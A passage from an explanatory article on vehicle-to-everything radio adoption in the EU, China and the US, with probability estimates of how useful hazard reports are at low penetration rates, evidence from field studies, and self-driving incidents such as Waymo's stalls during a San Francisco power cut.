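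The EU doesn't require the radios either. In 2019 member states rejected a regulation that would have set common technical rules, partly because they disagreed about which radio to favour. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, gives carmakers a modest incentive by including local-hazard warnings among the driver aids it credits. NHTSA's 2022 proposal for updating its US safety ratings left V2X out.

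Volkswagen has built well over a million cars with the radio, but the EU has about 250 million cars, so probably around 1% or less of the vehicles on its roads send usable reports.

The European radios use DSRC. Telecompaper's *Qualcomm to add Japanese V2X frequency to Snapdragon auto chips* notes that the US, the EU, China and India are converging on 5.9 GHz, while Japan uses 760 MHz. Even on a shared band, a Golf built for Germany couldn't exchange messages directly with a new roadside unit in Texas.

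### China: more roadside units than equipped cars can use

China has gone furthest with roadside equipment. In 2024 its government chose 20 cities and city groups to pilot what it calls vehicle-road-cloud integration, in which roadside sensors and city servers share data with cars. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) counts more than 11,000 roadside units nationwide. Even if all of them were in the pilot areas, each area would have only about 550 on average.

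Cars have lagged behind. TechInsights found fewer than 30 mass-production models with C-V2X and put penetration at around 4% in 2025. It expects about 25% by 2030 if the government tightens its requirements, especially for cars that can drive themselves part of the time. These percentages probably refer to new cars, in which case the share of all cars on the road is far lower. China has more than 300 million cars, and roughly 27 million are sold there each year, so at 4%, a year's sales would add about a million cars with C-V2X, or a third of 1% of all cars.

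That was still enough to overtake Europe. ABI Research's *New Vehicle Shipments with V2X by Technology* (2025) reports that C-V2X rose from 57% of onboard-unit shipments in 2022 to 82% in 2025, and attributes the increase to China.

### What a low penetration rate allows

Suppose 5% of vehicles have radios, spread at random through traffic. A warning that two particular cars are about to collide at a junction needs a radio in both, and the chance of that is

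0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

A stopped car is easier to report, because any equipped vehicle near it will do. If *p* is the penetration rate and *n* vehicles are near the hazard, the chance that at least one can report it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 20 vehicles at 5%, this is 64%.

| Penetration rate | Two given vehicles both have radios | At least one of 20 can report | At least two of 20 can report |
|---|---|---|---|
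| 1% | 0.01% | 18% | 2% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 64% | 26% |
| 10% | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| 30% | 9% | 99.9% | 99% |

The 64% and the 0.25% aren't quite comparable, because the first leaves out whether the approaching car has a radio to receive the report. Accounting for this across all traffic lowers the 64% to 3.2%, which is still 13 times the 0.25% for pairs. If the ego vehicle has a radio, the figures to compare are 64% for the stopped car and 5% for any particular car on a collision course.

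Hazard reports become useful long before collision warnings between pairs of cars, which work only when both cars have radios, so the first buyers would rarely get one. NHTSA estimated in 2017 that two such warnings, for crossing traffic and for left turns, could prevent 439,000 to 615,000 US crashes a year once every vehicle had them. If only 5% of vehicles were equipped, and these were spread at random, the warnings would prevent 0.25% as many crashes, or about 1,100 to 1,500 a year.

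A second independent report can turn a doubtful warning into a near-certain one, as in the earlier example of a rare hazard. At 5%, a second sender is available in only about a quarter of cases (last column of the table), so an ego vehicle would usually have to act on one unconfirmed report.

The 64% also depends on every equipped vehicle noticing and reporting the hazard. Many radios on the road today transmit only the sender's own state and a few kinds of hazard notice, so a passing car may be unable to report a stopped car that has no radio. If only half the equipped vehicles reported it, the chance would fall to 40%.

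The chance that an equipped vehicle has already passed a hazard also grows with time. On a road that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour in one direction, 20 vehicles pass in a minute. If someone arrives a minute after a car breaks down, there is a 64% chance that an equipped vehicle got there first. After 10 seconds, when only three or four vehicles have passed, the chance is about 16%. While few vehicles are equipped, reports are therefore much better at covering roadworks, debris and long-standing queues than a crash that has just happened. At night, when there is little traffic, they may not cover even the longer-lasting hazards.

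### How roadside units and mandates change the numbers

Where a roadside unit has sensors, only the car receiving the warning needs a radio. At a junction with such a unit, the chance that a car can get a warning about crossing traffic rises from 0.25% to 5%, or to nearly 100% for a self-driving fleet in which every vehicle has a radio. If a quarter of junctions had these units, the average chance across all junctions would be slightly more than 1.25%, just over five times the figure without them.

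This applies only to units with sensors. A radio connected to a traffic light can broadcast whether the light is red, but it can't detect a car approaching from the side if that car has no radio. The US plan's targets count "V2X-enabled" junctions, which may have no sensors.

A mandate would raise the penetration rate quickly at first. Americans buy about 16 million new light vehicles a year and have roughly 290 million on the road, so a rule covering every new vehicle would take the rate past 5% in the first year and to about 27% after five years. Almost any lasting hazard on a busy road would then have an equipped vehicle nearby that could report it, but only about 7% of random pairs of vehicles could exchange messages.

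### What driverless cars and trucks use

Waymo's cars seem to drive using their own sensors, but when one detects a change to the road, it uploads the change and the rest of the fleet receives an updated map, sometimes after staff have checked it. This helps with closures and roadworks that last for hours or days, and lets the company route cars around them. The updates are too slow to help a car brake for a vehicle that stopped two seconds ago.

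Sharing within a fleet also avoids several of the problems of outside reports, because the vehicles have similar sensors and the company controls their clocks and maps and knows which software produced each detection. But coverage is a weakness. If one vehicle in 200 on a city's streets belongs to the fleet, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the 20 vehicles near a hazard belongs to it.

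Truck operators have more to gain from distant reports because trucks take a long distance to stop, but Aurora's public material emphasises longer-range lidar. Road agencies are building services for trucks with drivers. Chace (2026), in *The Need for Speed*, told a US Senate subcommittee that Texas and North Carolina are setting up freight corridors with in-cab alerts about work zones, weather and incidents. A driverless truck could use the same information, but its developer would first have to convert alerts meant for a person into data the truck's planner can use. Work-zone feeds are easier to use for choosing a route, because a route planner can tolerate a closure report that is an hour out of date or a few hundred metres off.

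Vehicles have used such reports for live driving decisions mostly in trials, such as the merging tests in Ulm. In 2021 Baidu and Tsinghua University demonstrated Apollo Air, in which cars drove on public roads in China using only roadside sensing. Unlike in the cautious design described earlier, the car loses its view of the road when the link fails. The demonstration showed what the roadside equipment could do, but it was not a safety trial.

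The US government is still looking for a prototype. In 2026 the Department of Transportation offered up to $5 million for projects that combine connectivity with automation in a carmaker's vehicle and test it with a state or local agency. Proposals were due on September 28.

### Has it helped?

The road trials in Helsinki and Ulm, described earlier, didn't measure crashes. Three other field studies report benefits, but they measured different things:

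| Study | What acted on the messages | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowplows, Salt Lake City | Traffic lights | Crash rates | Larger fall on equipped routes |
| Pedestrian warnings, Tampa | Human drivers | Estimated crashes avoided | 21 |
| Digital alerts, Illinois | Human drivers | Reaction distance and harsh braking | Earlier reactions, less harsh braking |

Only the snowplow result is based on crash rates. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* describes how snowplows in Utah used radio messages to get green lights on five corridors. Crash rates fell more on the equipped routes than on comparison routes. But the plows may have made the roads safer by clearing snow sooner, which doesn't involve cars receiving reports of hazards ahead. School buses using the same kind of message made 40% fewer stops, also because the messages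 changed the lights.

The road authority estimated that its warnings had prevented 21 potential crashes in Tampa. That number can't be checked directly, and some of those drivers might have braked in time without a warning.

The Illinois study, which Chace cited, comes closest to testing a report from farther down the road. Approaching drivers received an alert about an emergency vehicle through a navigation app or the car's display. According to Chace, the alert increased their reaction distance four times more than emergency lights alone did. Chace leads ITS America, an advocacy group whose members include technology companies, so it would be useful to repeat the study elsewhere. The result also may not apply to self-driving cars. Alerts probably help people partly by getting their attention, which a computer doesn't need when the flashing lights are already in view. Alerts would help a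 self-driving car mainly when the emergency vehicle was out of view or beyond sensor range.

The 2026 demonstrations in Texas and Utah tested whether the equipment worked. During a storm in Texas, drivers could barely make out the traffic lights, but the radio system kept sending the state of the signals and detecting pedestrians. This is good evidence that the link can keep working in heavy rain, but it doesn't show how many crashes the warnings would prevent.

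Researchers often measure braking or detection because crashes are too rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in crashes at the usual 95% confidence level, a study would need about 1,500 crashes in the group without reports. US drivers have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles, so each group would have to drive about 750 million miles, almost four times the driverless total that Waymo has reported. A study could need fewer miles if it concentrated on places where hidden hazards are common, or if it counted near misses, provided that near misses predict crashes.

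### Incidents where outside information was missing

Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the US National Transportation Safety Board, said in 2024 that V2X could potentially have prevented crashes that killed four people. This is a judgement about what a warning might have done. Preventing the crashes would also have required radios in the right vehicles and drivers who responded in time.

For self-driving cars, the incidents are fewer and harder to interpret. In August 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco drove into wet concrete at a roadworks site and got stuck. With an up-to-date closure notice, it could have taken another street. But city officials said cones and workers with flags had marked the site, so better use of the car's own sensors might have been enough.

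A clearer example is the power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, which put out traffic lights across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo explained that its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that some cars had to wait. Each car's sensors could detect that the light in front of it was out, but the cars had no information that lights were out across the area. Waymo responded with a software update that gives them information about power outages.

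Direct radio from the traffic lights might not have solved this problem, because a roadside unit without backup power stops transmitting when the power goes out. A message from the power company or the city over the mobile network could have reached the whole fleet, and it would have been useful even if it arrived several minutes late.
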